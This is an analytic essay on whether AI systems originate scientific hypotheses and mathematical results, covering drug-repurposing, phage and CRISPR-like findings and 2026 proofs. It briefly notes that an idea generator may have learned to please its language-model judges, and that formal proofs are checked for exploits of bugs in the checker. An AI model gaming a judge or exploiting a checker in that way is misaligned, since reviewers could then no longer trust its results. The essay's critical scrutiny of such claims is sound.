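SciJudge also predicted citations for papers published after its training, so it hadn't merely memorised which papers were highly cited. But a year or two of citations is too little to identify an idea that people ignore for decades. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, and such papers would count as bad examples in the training data.

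Using a learned judge to train an idea generator makes this more serious, because the generator learns to produce ideas the judge scores highly. Tong's team trained a generator this way, and three language models preferred its ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, though nobody carried out the ideas. When the team trained the generator with a judge that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what language models prefer.

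### When testing is cheap

Judgement matters less when people can test many ideas. Take the thousand ideas and the judge with r = 0.35 again, and suppose that a test reveals an idea's true quality:

| Ideas tested, starting with the top-scored | Expected quality of the best one found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | about 2.4 |
| 100 | about 3.0 |
| All 1,000 | 3.2 |

Testing ten ideas instead of one improves the result slightly more than doubling r, which would raise it to 2.3. A weak judge that narrows a thousand ideas to a hundred is good enough if someone can test all hundred.

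In mathematics and computing, researchers can often check whether an idea works. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language or measure whether a program runs faster. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with its researchers, describes how the company's AlphaEvolve system writes many candidate programs, scores them automatically, keeps the best and builds the next generation from them. Much AI research also takes fairly little computing to test. Kanke could run every proposed experiment because each had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, though the full projects in Si's later study took far longer.

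Testing is much slower in biology and medicine. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI can now propose hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can check them. Automated laboratories help, but Google DeepMind notes that they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. For a disease that takes years to develop, a research group may be able to test only one or two hypotheses, so its success depends largely on choosing a good one first. The same is true of experiments that need a new telescope or particle accelerator.

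Easy testing also shows only whether a hypothesis is true, not whether it is worth pursuing. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or deep, and AlphaEvolve can only improve a score that someone has defined. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

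## Have experiments confirmed original hypotheses from AI?

Experiments have confirmed several hypotheses that came from AI systems, mostly in biology. How much a confirmation is worth depends on where the hypothesis came from, so the same five questions apply to each case:

- Who chose the problem?
- What did people give the system?
- How much was already in print?
- What did the test confirm?
- How many other proposals failed or went untested?

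### Islands that steal tails

The best-known case concerns how bacteria pass genes to one another, including those for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands. An island sits in a bacterium's chromosome until a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, attacks the cell. The island then copies itself, and the copies leave the cell inside particles made partly from phage parts. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA.

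In 2023 Penadés's group described a family of islands that make their own heads and take only the tails from phages. A tail usually fits one species of bacterium or a few close relatives, so it was unclear why the same islands kept turning up in quite different species.

When Penadés tried Google's Co-Scientist, his group had an answer but had not published it. They had found that infected cells release heads without tails, which can pick up tails from the phages of other species. The combined particle then infects whatever bacteria the tail fits.

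Penadés gave the system the puzzle, a short summary of the background and a couple of papers, but not the answer. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that the islands widen their range by taking tails from many different phages. Surprised, he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He and his colleagues published the comparison in the journal *Cell* in 2025.

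Michael Le Page pointed out in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that one of the supplied papers was the group's own from 2023, whose title says that the islands steal phage tails "to spread in nature". With that paper in the prompt, the reasoning is short:

1. The tail decides which bacteria a particle can infect. This is textbook knowledge.
2. These islands take their tails from phages. This is the 2023 result.
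3. The same islands live in several species. This is the puzzle.
4. So they probably take tails from phages that infect several species.

Penadés replied that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. His own group also had those bits and had written one of them. According to Le Page, the researchers had assumed that an island could only take tails from a phage in the same cell, which rules out the fourth step. Perhaps the system succeeded because it did not rely on that assumption, which is also why newcomers to a field sometimes succeed.

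This hypothesis is meaningful because it explains something puzzling and changes how microbiologists think genes travel. The test was unusually clean, because the group had done the experiments without knowing what the system would propose. But the group had already found the answer, so the field would have learned it without the system. Newspapers contrasted the system's two days with the group's decade, although much of that decade went into experiments, which Co-Scientist didn't do. Penadés considered the other four hypotheses plausible too, and his laboratory began work on one it had not thought of.

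### Old drugs for new diseases

Most of Co-Scientist's other laboratory results concern drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs. Gottweis and colleagues included several of these in their May 2026 *Nature* paper.

One set concerns liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Gary Peltz, who studies the disease at Stanford University, chose the problem, and the system proposed three kinds of drug that act on the chemical marks and proteins controlling which genes a cell uses. Peltz's group tested them on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish, and two of the three reduced scarring. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators approved in 2006 for a skin lymphoma. Peltz had also picked two drugs himself from the literature, and neither worked.

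The numbers are very small, so the system's apparent advantage could be luck. If two of the five drugs were always going to work and the picks were random, both would be among the system's three choices 30% of the time (3 of the 10 possible pairs).

The case for originality is weaker still, though the drugs were a sensible choice. Steven O'Reilly, a fibrosis researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that they were already well known to work against scarring. One of the two successful types blocks a protein called BRD4, and a 2015 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was titled "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis". The other type had shown effects on the liver's scar-forming cells in the 1990s.

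Experiments on acute myeloid leukaemia tested both familiar and less familiar proposals. In the version of the paper Google released in February 2025, experts chose five of the system's proposed drugs that already had some supporting evidence, and three of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish. The team then tried three compounds with no published evidence for this disease, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in three types of leukaemia cell.

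KIRA6 is the more original proposal. It was meant to block IRE1α, a protein that senses stress inside a cell, and the hypothesis was that leukaemia cells depend on that protein. However, a 2019 study had found that KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias. The cells' deaths therefore don't establish that the hypothesis about IRE1α is right. To test it, someone would have to remove IRE1α from the cells and see whether they still died. Killing cells in a dish is also far from treating patients. Wong, Siah and Lo estimated in 2019 that only 3.4% of cancer drug programmes that start human trials end in approval.

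### Robin and the ageing eye

Robin, the other system in *Nature* that month, did more of the work between the question and the answer. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, built it from agents that search the literature and an agent that analyses data, using models from the first half of 2025. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. From there the work went in rounds:

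1. Robin read the literature and compared possible causes of the disease. Behind the retina lies a layer of cells that swallow the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells. When this layer fails, debris builds up. Robin proposed that a drug which made these cells swallow more might help.
2. It suggested a laboratory test of swallowing and ranked about 30 candidate drugs, using an LLM judge to compare them in pairs.
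3. People tested some of the candidates on cultured cells. A laboratory compound that blocks ROCK, an enzyme involved in the cell's internal skeleton, did best.
4. Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. It worked better than the first compound.
5. Robin proposed measuring which genes the treated cells switched on. The results pointed to ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of cells.

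According to FutureHouse, nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before, and that may well be true of the exact pairing. But biologists had long used ROCK blockers to grow these cells, others had tested them in animals with the "wet" form of macular degeneration, and genetic studies had already linked ABCA1 to the disease. Robin combined facts that were already closely related.

The experiment confirmed that ripasudil makes cultured cells swallow more, but it did not test whether that slows dry macular degeneration, which is what would matter to patients. A trial in people would take years because the disease progresses slowly. Still, Robin went further than Co-Scientist by using the first results to improve its second proposal. This was easier because the amount the cells swallowed gave it a clear number to raise.

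### A pattern beside an enzyme

Penadés, Peltz and FutureHouse each started with a specific puzzle or disease. The discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 started with a broader search. That spring, the company had formed a biology group with its own laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the group asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA, the cell's working copy of its genetic text, back into DNA. Bacteria often use them to fight off viruses.

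One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions they found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read. (The "950 agents" of the headlines are these sessions.)

The announced result came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a phage, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its three parts are the enzyme, a neighboring partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

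The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. In CRISPR, the repeats separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to the DNA it should cut. Anthropic's scientists found that ART's repeats also produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the repeats probably do something, though Anthropic does not know what. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's technical report, the authors "have not shown that the RT is active".

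The agent clearly had the first of the four skills that lead from an anomaly to a hypothesis, because it noticed something odd that nobody had told it to look for. But the pattern it noticed is an observation, not a proposed answer. The closest thing to a hypothesis here is the suggestion that, since ART is laid out like CRISPR, its RNAs may also guide the enzyme somewhere, which nobody has confirmed.

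Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) itself places the work in the tradition of CRISPR, which began with somebody noticing odd repeats. The history gives a sense of what remains to be done:

- In 1987 a Japanese group reported strange repeats in the DNA of *E. coli* and wrote that it did not know what they meant.
- In 2005 three groups noticed that the sequences between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Francisco Mojica's group proposed that they formed an immune memory.
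- In 2007 researchers working on yoghurt bacteria tested the idea and confirmed it.
- In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that scientists could direct the cutting enzyme to a sequence of their choice.

The 2005 hypothesis is the meaningful one. ART is roughly at the 1987 stage, though far better tools are now available for the next step.

Many biologists objected on similar grounds. One wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly (O'Donnell, *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, MIT Technology Review, 2026). But Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports more reactions. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at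 Austin thought that such systems do grunt work well when experts direct them, and added that most of the paper's six authors were experienced molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the shift was real, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

### Who saw it first?

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme in ART. The company claimed only that nobody had described the repeats and the partner gene. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that claim. He and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes, which they nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years, since he came across them in unusually large phages. He told the *New York Times* that they had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing.

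Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those conversations, which would be contamination because the answer would already have been in the training text. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that settles the matter. According to Recul, Mestre does not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has stopped using Claude all the same.

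Independent discovery is a good explanation that doesn't require a leak. The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene, so anyone who studied that stretch of DNA closely had a fair chance of seeing them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the *New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems". Similarly, Adams and Le Verrier calculated the position of Neptune independently within a year of each other.

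Mestre and Penadés both had unpublished results that an AI system then matched, and both wondered whether the system had seen them. Penadés had set up the test himself and knew exactly what he had typed in, but nobody kept such a record for ART. To show that its system found something independently, a company would need to fix the training data and the prompt in advance and let outsiders inspect both.

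The dispute also shows that whether a finding is "new to the field" can depend on whether unpublished work counts. ART was new to the published literature, but the few specialists probably already had it in their notebooks. Science normally gives priority to whoever publishes first, which favours a system that can go from search to announcement in months over a doctoral student who wants to know what a discovery does before writing it up.

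### Does recombination count?

Olivier Elemento, a computational biologist at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, said of Co-Scientist and Robin that the hypotheses confirmed so far mostly recombine known facts. The hypotheses about vorinostat, ripasudil and even phage tails support his view, since each combined findings that other people had published.

Much admired human work also combines existing elements. Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize in 1993 for PCR, the method of copying DNA that laboratories everywhere now use. It combines short DNA starters, an enzyme that copies DNA, and repeated heating and cooling, all of which biologists already had. The chemical company DuPont challenged the patents, arguing that a 1971 paper had already described the idea, but a jury disagreed. Mullis himself granted that he had combined existing elements, and said that inventors always do this.

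In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues analysed which pairs of journals 17.9 million papers cited together. Papers that drew mostly on conventional pairings but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited, which suggests that scientists value good combinations of existing work.

So recombination can't disqualify an idea, or most science would be disqualified too. Patent law has long dealt with this problem by requiring an invention to be both new and not obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. In 2007 the US Supreme Court added that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it only produces predictable results.

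By that standard the AI proposals differ a lot. The BRD4 drugs for liver fibrosis fail because they weren't a novel idea. Ripasudil was novel, but trying another ROCK blocker was predictable once the first had worked. Robin's earlier decision to look for drugs that make the cells swallow more was more interesting, though a specialist might well have thought of that too. The stolen-tails hypothesis is the strongest case, because the leading specialists had all the pieces and for some time did not connect them. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would also do well. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with Raynaud's alone, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another illness.

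None of these cases required rejecting a widely accepted belief, as some human ideas have. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that the agent causing scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, was a protein with no genes. The mathematician J. S. Griffith had already suggested in 1967 how a protein might do this. But biologists believed that anything infectious had to carry genes, and many were openly hostile to Prusiner's idea. He won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1997. Nobody could have reached the idea by combining accepted facts, because it contradicted one of them. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about tails conflicted only with an assumption that one research group had made.

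### Who gets the credit?

Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to Bot Mutiny's account of the technical report, the search ran without human intervention until the agents had filed their reports. After that, the authors directed the analysis, and Claude wrote and ran the code.

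O'Donnell objects that AI companies present their systems as discoverers when they could present them as tools, like microscopes. He writes that this fits badly with how science works, where knowledge comes from many people and a growing stock of instruments. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a microscope doesn't choose what to examine. The agent that found the repeats left the main line of the search to examine an apparent anomaly, without anyone telling it to.

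However, people chose where to search, and that choice drew on a lot of knowledge. Work on bacterial reverse transcriptases had already given biologists retrons, small systems that Shipman's laboratory adapts for editing genes, so anyone looking for new molecular tools would have considered these enzymes a promising place to search.

When humans make a discovery, the main credit usually goes to the person who worked out the answer, not the one who framed the question. Le Verrier gets most of the credit for Neptune because he worked out where it should be, although François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory, urged him to work on Uranus, and Galle searched the sky for the planet. If the same rule applied to machines, Robin would deserve much of the credit for ripasudil, since it proposed the mechanism, the test and the drug, while people chose the disease and did the laboratory work.

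Credit also identifies who answers for a claim that turns out to be false. For this reason, *Nature*'s publisher has refused since 2023 to list language models as authors. If ART turns out to do nothing, the reputations of six scientists and a company could suffer. It seems reasonable to say that an AI system originated an idea and still hold people responsible for it, but the scientific reward system has no good way to record both.

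Developers also have an interest in showing that AI can generate original hypotheses. Google, FutureHouse and Anthropic each reported their own system's successes and chose which ones to publish. Outsiders don't know how many research goals scientists have given these systems without getting anything useful back, so they can't yet calculate how often AI hypotheses succeed in the laboratory.

| | Gene transfer (Co-Scientist) | Repurposed drugs (Co-Scientist) | Eye disease (Robin) | ART (Claude Mythos 5) |
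|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Penadés | Peltz for the liver, Google's team and clinicians for leukaemia | FutureHouse | Anthropic chose the enzyme family, an agent chose where to look |
| What did people give it? | The puzzle, a summary and key papers | A research goal and criteria | The name of the disease, then laboratory data | One brief and a protein database |
| What was already in print? | All the pieces | For the liver, most of the answer; for KIRA6, little on this leukaemia | The drug, its target and related uses | The enzyme, but not the repeats |
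| What did the test confirm? | The mechanism | Effects in cells and organoids | More swallowing in cultured cells | That the repeats produce RNA, not what they are for |
| What else was proposed? | Four more hypotheses, one of which the group took up | One of three liver drug types failed, as did two of five and two of three leukaemia candidates; most of the list went untested | About 30 drugs in the first list, of which people tested some | 18 more reports |

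## Do AI's mathematical results contain original ideas?

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whereas it will take years to learn whether ripasudil slows macular degeneration. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspected were true but had not proved. The results are correct, but it is still unclear how much originality they required.

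Proving someone else's conjecture is a different achievement from finding a counterexample or an algorithm that people thought could not exist, and both differ from posing a conjecture or concept that other mathematicians take up.

| 2026 | Result | AI system | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Unexpected construction |
| August | New result on the zeros of the zeta function | Unreleased Claude model | Proof |
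| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI model | Construction that settles a posed question |
| October | Faster 3SUM and shortest-path algorithms | Unreleased Claude model | Refutation of two hypotheses |
| October | Faster 3SAT algorithm | OpenAI model | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Proof |
| November | Linear-time spanning-tree algorithm | GPT-6.2 Astra | Construction people had long looked for |

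Nothing in the last column is a new conjecture.

### Two wrong beliefs about algorithms

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the usual method takes about n³ steps for n points. After trying for decades to lower these exponents, researchers adopted the hypotheses that neither can be lowered, and used them to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

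In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives his reasons for believing both hypotheses. His main reason is that many people had tried and failed to beat the usual methods, which he admits is not mathematical evidence.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the 3SUM saving is a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1% fewer steps, and the algorithm's overheads are enormous. But the refutation also gives faster algorithms for dozens of related problems.

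An unreleased Claude model found the algorithm, and the two computer scientists simplified and extended it. It works like this:

1. Known methods convert both problems into one about multiplying tables of numbers. The first table has N rows and D columns, the second has D rows and N columns, and D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, of which only about N²/√D matter.
2. Computing those entries one at a time takes D multiplications each, or N²√D in total. Computing the whole product by a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 takes roughly N². The new algorithm has to beat both.
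3. Coppersmith's method splits the multiplication into smaller ones again and again, like a branching tree, and does the real work at the tips. Each split uses an identity from 1981 by Arnold Schönhage, which computes two small products at once.
4. The new idea is to skip every branch that leads to no wanted entry.

Skipping branches is an obvious-sounding idea that could easily have saved nothing, because each entry needs many tips and the wanted entries together might have needed nearly all of them. With Schönhage's identity, each entry needs one tip of its own and shares all its others with many entries, so the wanted entries together need only about N²/D^(1/18) tips.

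If D is 10,000, 1% of the entries matter. Ignoring overheads, the one-at-a-time method then takes 100 × N² steps, Coppersmith's takes N², and the improved version of the new method takes about 0.56 × N². That version of the theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, or 10⁷², which is far larger than any table a computer could process.

### Surprise or skill?

The result astonished specialists, but its ingredients were more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had unsuccessfully tried similar approaches with other identities. Vassilevska Williams had long suspected that a related set of conjectures from 2019 was false. In 2023, her student Shyan Akmal wrote up their failed attempts to refute the conjectures, but no one followed up on the notes.

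After seeing Claude's proof, she tested how close they had been. She gave two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the old notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper that posed the 2019 conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and one more prompt produced the algorithm needed for 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

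She concludes that human work had brought the field within about an hour of the answer. But the experiment also suggests that the unreleased model worked out the approach for itself, because the public models needed the notes, which were unpublished. Vassilevska Williams also knew by then which of Coppersmith's papers to attach, which gave the public models a large hint.

According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm that undermined that assumption. It produced 16 million tokens of output in the session, with no human input.

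The algorithm therefore uses known tools skillfully and adds one new step. That step was not obvious, since leading specialists had looked for it and missed it. By the patent lawyers' standard, the algorithm does at least as well as Co-Scientist's hypothesis about stolen tails.

### A proof nobody has read

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the important zeros of what is now called the zeta function lie on a single line. If they do, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x.

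On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It covers both the hypothesis and a generalised version. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s for a version of the hypothesis about curves. In outline, Stepanov limited the number of points, N, on a curve by building a polynomial of degree d that is zero m times at each point, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. Such a polynomial has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most d/m. For a given d, a larger m gives a tighter limit.

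Testing for repeated zeros involves derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. By Alpöge's account, he chose which two ideas to combine and in what setting, and Claude then outpaced him. As an example, he cites Claude's suggestion that the chain have √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. He expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

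This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Outsiders can't yet judge how new the ideas are, because no readable proof exists. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), derives the result from thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

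*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". The program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. Both the move and the proof came as a shock, but Go players could study the move the same day and see why it was good, while number theorists may need years to do the same with the proof.

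A smaller result from August has better outside support. Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis. All 650 ideas from its first round failed, but it later proved something new about the proportion of zeros that lie on the critical line. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one.

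### Borrowed methods and long searches

Other results owe more to people. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. In September OpenAI released a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine said that, if the proof held up, it would be the most important an AI model had yet produced. But according to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who works on these equations, insists that the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. Their method depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows, though many experts had pictured the problem without one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger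 solution in November.

According to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, if a certain determinant of a polynomial map has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Anyone can confirm it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. But a counterexample doesn't necessarily explain why a conjecture that looked true for so long is false.

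The records for elliptic curves came mostly from search. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent fractional solutions it has. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explains in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Setting more records doesn't settle the much deeper question of whether ranks can grow forever.

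The spanning-tree algorithm is a clearer case of AI originating the ideas. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have been able to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, but only by using random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) remove the randomness in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Researchers rarely have a reason to understate their share of a major result, so this is more convincing than the same claim from an AI company.

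### Machines that pose conjectures

Programs have posed conjectures for forty years. In the mid-1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program for graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It stored a collection of graphs, calculated quantities for each one, and proposed inequalities that held for every graph in the collection. One was that the average distance between points is never more than the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. In a row of four points, for example, the average distance is about 1.7 and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the inequality in 1988.

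Without a filter, Graffiti would have produced too many trivial inequalities. A later version kept a new inequality only if it gave a sharper limit than all the existing ones for at least one stored graph. This is a crude form of judgement, but it worked well enough that other mathematicians published papers on the program's conjectures.

The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, searched for formulas for constants such as e and π. It computed huge numbers of continued fractions and looked for values that matched. One of its finds was:

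e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))

Stopping the formula at the 8 gives 3.78443, and the true value is 3.78442. A numerical match like this is a conjecture, and people soon proved several such conjectures. The number theorist Frank Calegari objected that some of the formulas followed easily from classical results, so they were hardly new to mathematics, though probably new to the machine.

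Also in 2021, Google DeepMind and the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature (a whole number from algebra) using measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. The network succeeded far more often than chance, which suggested an unknown connection between the two. The team then found that three of the measurements mattered most to the prediction. Lackenby and Juhász used these three to define a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Their first version of the conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected one.

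Newer systems have gone somewhat further. In 2025 the Ramanujan Machine's developers used language models to collect 385 formulas for π from the literature, and software proved links between 94% of them. The software derived 43% of the formulas from a single mathematical object, which people had defined a few years earlier after studying the Ramanujan Machine's output. The same year, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For some, AlphaEvolve turned good answers for small numbers into a general formula, which is a conjecture until somebody proves it.

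The best-known AI results of 2026 all answer questions that people had asked. After the old hypotheses about algorithms were refuted, people proposed the replacements. Computational Complexity suggests that 3SUM might need about n^1.5 steps and APSP about n^2.5. It also offers a weaker version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's October algorithm had refuted. The original hypothesis says that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3SAT grows exponentially with its number of variables. Gasarch expects the new 3SUM conjecture to last only until an AI system finds an algorithm that takes n^1.499999 steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest building on a variant of their table problem that the new algorithm doesn't speed up.

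These replacements are not deep, and a language model could surely write similar ones. A conjecture is valuable when others find it worth building on, as they did with 3SUM, and it takes years to learn whether they will.

### The Birch test

In 2024 Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev proposed a standard for AI discoveries in mathematics, named after Bryan Birch, co-author of one of the field's most famous conjectures. A discovery passes if it meets three conditions:

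- It is automatic: the AI system makes it without human guidance.
- It is interpretable: mathematicians can state it precisely and understand it.
- It is non-trivial: specialists find it worth working on.

No discovery had met all the conditions at the time. The closest was "murmurations", a wavy pattern that appears when one averages certain numbers over many elliptic curves. In 2022, He's group found it while trying to understand how a program could distinguish curves of different rank. The pattern was precise, and number theorists began studying it at once. But it failed the first condition because a person, the student Alexey Pozdnyakov, had noticed it.

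The 3SUM algorithm seems to pass a generous reading of the test, because the model worked without human input and specialists care a great deal about the result. However, two experts had to rewrite the proof before most readers could follow it. The Riemann proof fails the first condition because Alpöge guided it, and for now it fails the second too. The test was designed for new patterns and conjectures, and it doesn't fit proofs well. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly worth working on, but that reflects Riemann's judgement rather than Claude's.

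### Solving is a proxy

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A good problem is useful partly because people have to invent concepts to solve it.

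The Riemann proof is a better example of their worry than anything available in September. It settles the question, but so far no one has learned from it why the answer is correct. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", and a proof of 17 million lines is too long for that. In July he also thought that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, a view that was out of date four months later.

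There are two good answers to the declaration. First, understanding can come after the proof. Alpöge regards the release as a first step and expects rapid simplification, and people have already simplified the 3SUM proof enough for a non-specialist to follow. Second, a solution can expose a false belief that people had built on for decades, which improves understanding even if a machine found the solution. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result "a great success" for the field whose central hypotheses it refuted.

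Neither answer addresses the medallists' concern about incentives. If companies reward solved problems, nobody is paying for the slower work of explaining the solutions. Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) describes an October meeting at Harvard where 32 mathematicians discussed how to evaluate and share research.

### Why proofs are different

Every step in a formal proof follows from agreed starting points by fixed rules. A small program can therefore check it without "knowing" what the theorem is about. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Buzzard had posed for any such proof:

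1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checking program?

Within a day, independent mathematicians had answered all four for the Riemann proof. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, ran a second, separately written checker, and found no errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil released a human-written draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The expert Brian Conrad had examined it closely for months and thought it promising. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in its 940 pages within hours.

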